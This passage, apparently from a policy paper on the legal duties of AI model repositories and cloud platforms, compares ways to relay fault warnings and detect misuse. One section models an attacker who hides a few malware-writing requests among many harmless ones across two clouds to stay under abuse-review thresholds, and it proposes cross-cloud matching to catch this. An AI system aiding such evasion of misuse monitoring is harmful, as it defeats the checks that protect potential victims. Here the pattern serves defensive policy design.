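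California's AB 853, signed in October 2025, places a duty directly on model repositories. From 1 January 2027, a website that offers generative AI systems for download may not knowingly provide one that lacks the labels state law requires. It is not yet clear how repositories will comply. Because the rule covers only knowing violations, they may have a reason not to test what they host.

China's rules require distributors to check a product's labelling, while California's law only forbids them from knowingly offering a system without the required labels. Neither would require a platform to tell its customers about a fault discovered later.

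### The recruitment fault, from Monday

Suppose S finds the parental-leave fault on a Monday and tells P the same day. P forwards the report to M on Tuesday, and M confirms the fault on Friday. Of P's 39 other customers on the faulty version, 11 run high-risk systems. The table shows what each form of duty would add if it were the only one in force.

| Form | Who learns of the fault | When | Who may hear nothing |
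|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms that promise warnings within two working days | The 11 high-risk customers | Second Tuesday | The other 28, and customers of other clouds |
| Incident hub that publishes once the developer has confirmed a fault | Anyone who checks the hub, on any cloud | Second Monday | Firms that don't check |
| Relay duty with a limit of one working day | All 39 customers, if M issues a warning | Second Monday | Customers of other clouds, unless M also informs those clouds |
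| Reporting duty | The national authority | Up to 15 days after P learns of actual harm | All 39 customers, unless the authority acts |
| Customer checks | Nobody new | Never | Everyone |

The relay duty works best here because it reaches every affected customer without requiring them to do anything. Its advantage over contract terms is that it also reaches the 28 firms outside the high-risk category, some of which rank people too. The hub is better for reaching customers of a second cloud and people who downloaded the weights. If half of P's 39 other customers checked the hub, about 20 would learn of the fault.

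Reporting to the authority is slow because a fault that has harmed nobody isn't a serious incident, and S's test used invented CVs. Suppose D reviews its old decisions and finds on the second Thursday that it unlawfully rejected several mothers. If P hears the same day, its report is due by the Friday of the fourth week. The authority could then investigate employers that had ignored the warning, which no other form on the list would achieve.

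Customer checks might help afterwards, because D can work out which rankings to review if P has kept records of who used which version and when. But none of the five forms requires anyone to inform the rejected applicants.

### One attacker on two clouds

Suppose an attacker uses AI models to write malware, through one account at P and another at a rival cloud, Q. From each account, the attacker sends six harmful requests a day among a thousand harmless ones. At the error rates assumed earlier, each account gets about seven flags a day, but reviewers examine only accounts with ten or more. Each cloud would therefore miss the attacker on about 98 days out of 100.

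Model contract terms would do little, since they govern relations between honest businesses. If both accounts used M's model, both clouds could agree to report misuse to M, but M could connect the accounts only if the reports identified them. The relay duty would help only if M had already issued a warning about the attacker's technique.

A hub could do much better if it compared accounts. P and Q could each send it a coded version of the payment details for any account with five or more flags in a day. About 370 honest accounts on each cloud would reach that threshold by chance each day. But even if the two clouds had the same 100,000 customers, only one or two honest customers a day would reach it on both (100,000 × 0.0037² ≈ 1.4). The attacker would reach it on both nearly every day, so reviewers would have a few accounts to examine instead of hundreds.

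Matching coded payment details across clouds would also flag security companies that test their own systems, and it would miss an attacker who used a different card on each cloud. Customer checks would reduce the second problem by giving both clouds a verified identity to compare. They would help less against someone who uses stolen access keys, since the verified identity would be the victim's. The coded payment details may still be personal data, in which case the hub would need a legal basis for comparing them.

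A duty to report serious incidents would apply only after the malware had done serious damage and somebody had traced it to P. An authority could then ask Q whether it had the same customer. Customer checks would make that question easier to answer, but by then the aim would be to identify the attacker rather than prevent the attack.

### Matching duties to control

Meyers and colleagues argue that a platform's role under the AI Act should depend partly on how much it supervises or curates the models it offers. Lawmakers could apply the same principle here and base each platform's duties on what it can already see and do.

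| Platform | What it controls | What it could owe |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer repository without accounts | The model's page | A machine-readable notice on the page |
| Large repository with accounts | The page and a list of registered users | The notice, and a message to users who downloaded the model |
| Managed model service | The running model and the customer list | Relaying warnings and reporting serious incidents |
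| Compute provider | The machines and the customer's account | Identity checks for very large jobs |

Under this scheme, a volunteer who receives a warning from M would only have to paste it onto a page. P would have to contact every customer using the faulty version. Duties would depend on the service, not the company, so Hugging Face would have a repository's duties for models that people download and a managed service's duties for demos it runs on its own machines.

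The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already grades duties this way. It has a separate category for "open-source software stewards", such as foundations that support free software meant for commercial use. Stewards need a security policy and must cooperate with the authorities, but they have far fewer obligations than manufacturers and don't face fines. A similar category for non-commercial repositories would let lawmakers ask for a notice without exposing volunteers to penalties designed for companies like Amazon.

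Curation could also add to a platform's duties. A platform that tests a model and recommends it for recruitment has claimed to know something about how well the model works for that purpose, whereas a repository that accepts every upload has not. It would be reasonable to expect the recommending platform to examine a credible report that its claim is wrong. However, platforms might stop testing models to avoid this extra duty. A fairer rule might require every large managed service to examine credible reports, whether or not it had tested the model, so that platforms could not avoid the duty by skipping tests.

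A repository could also give up control by abolishing accounts so that it had nobody to message, and a cloud company could do so by moving customers from its managed service to rented machines. A duty to relay a few warnings a year is probably too small a burden to cause either. Reporting duties backed by large fines might, so lawmakers would have to keep the penalties for managed services low enough that running a model for customers remained worthwhile.
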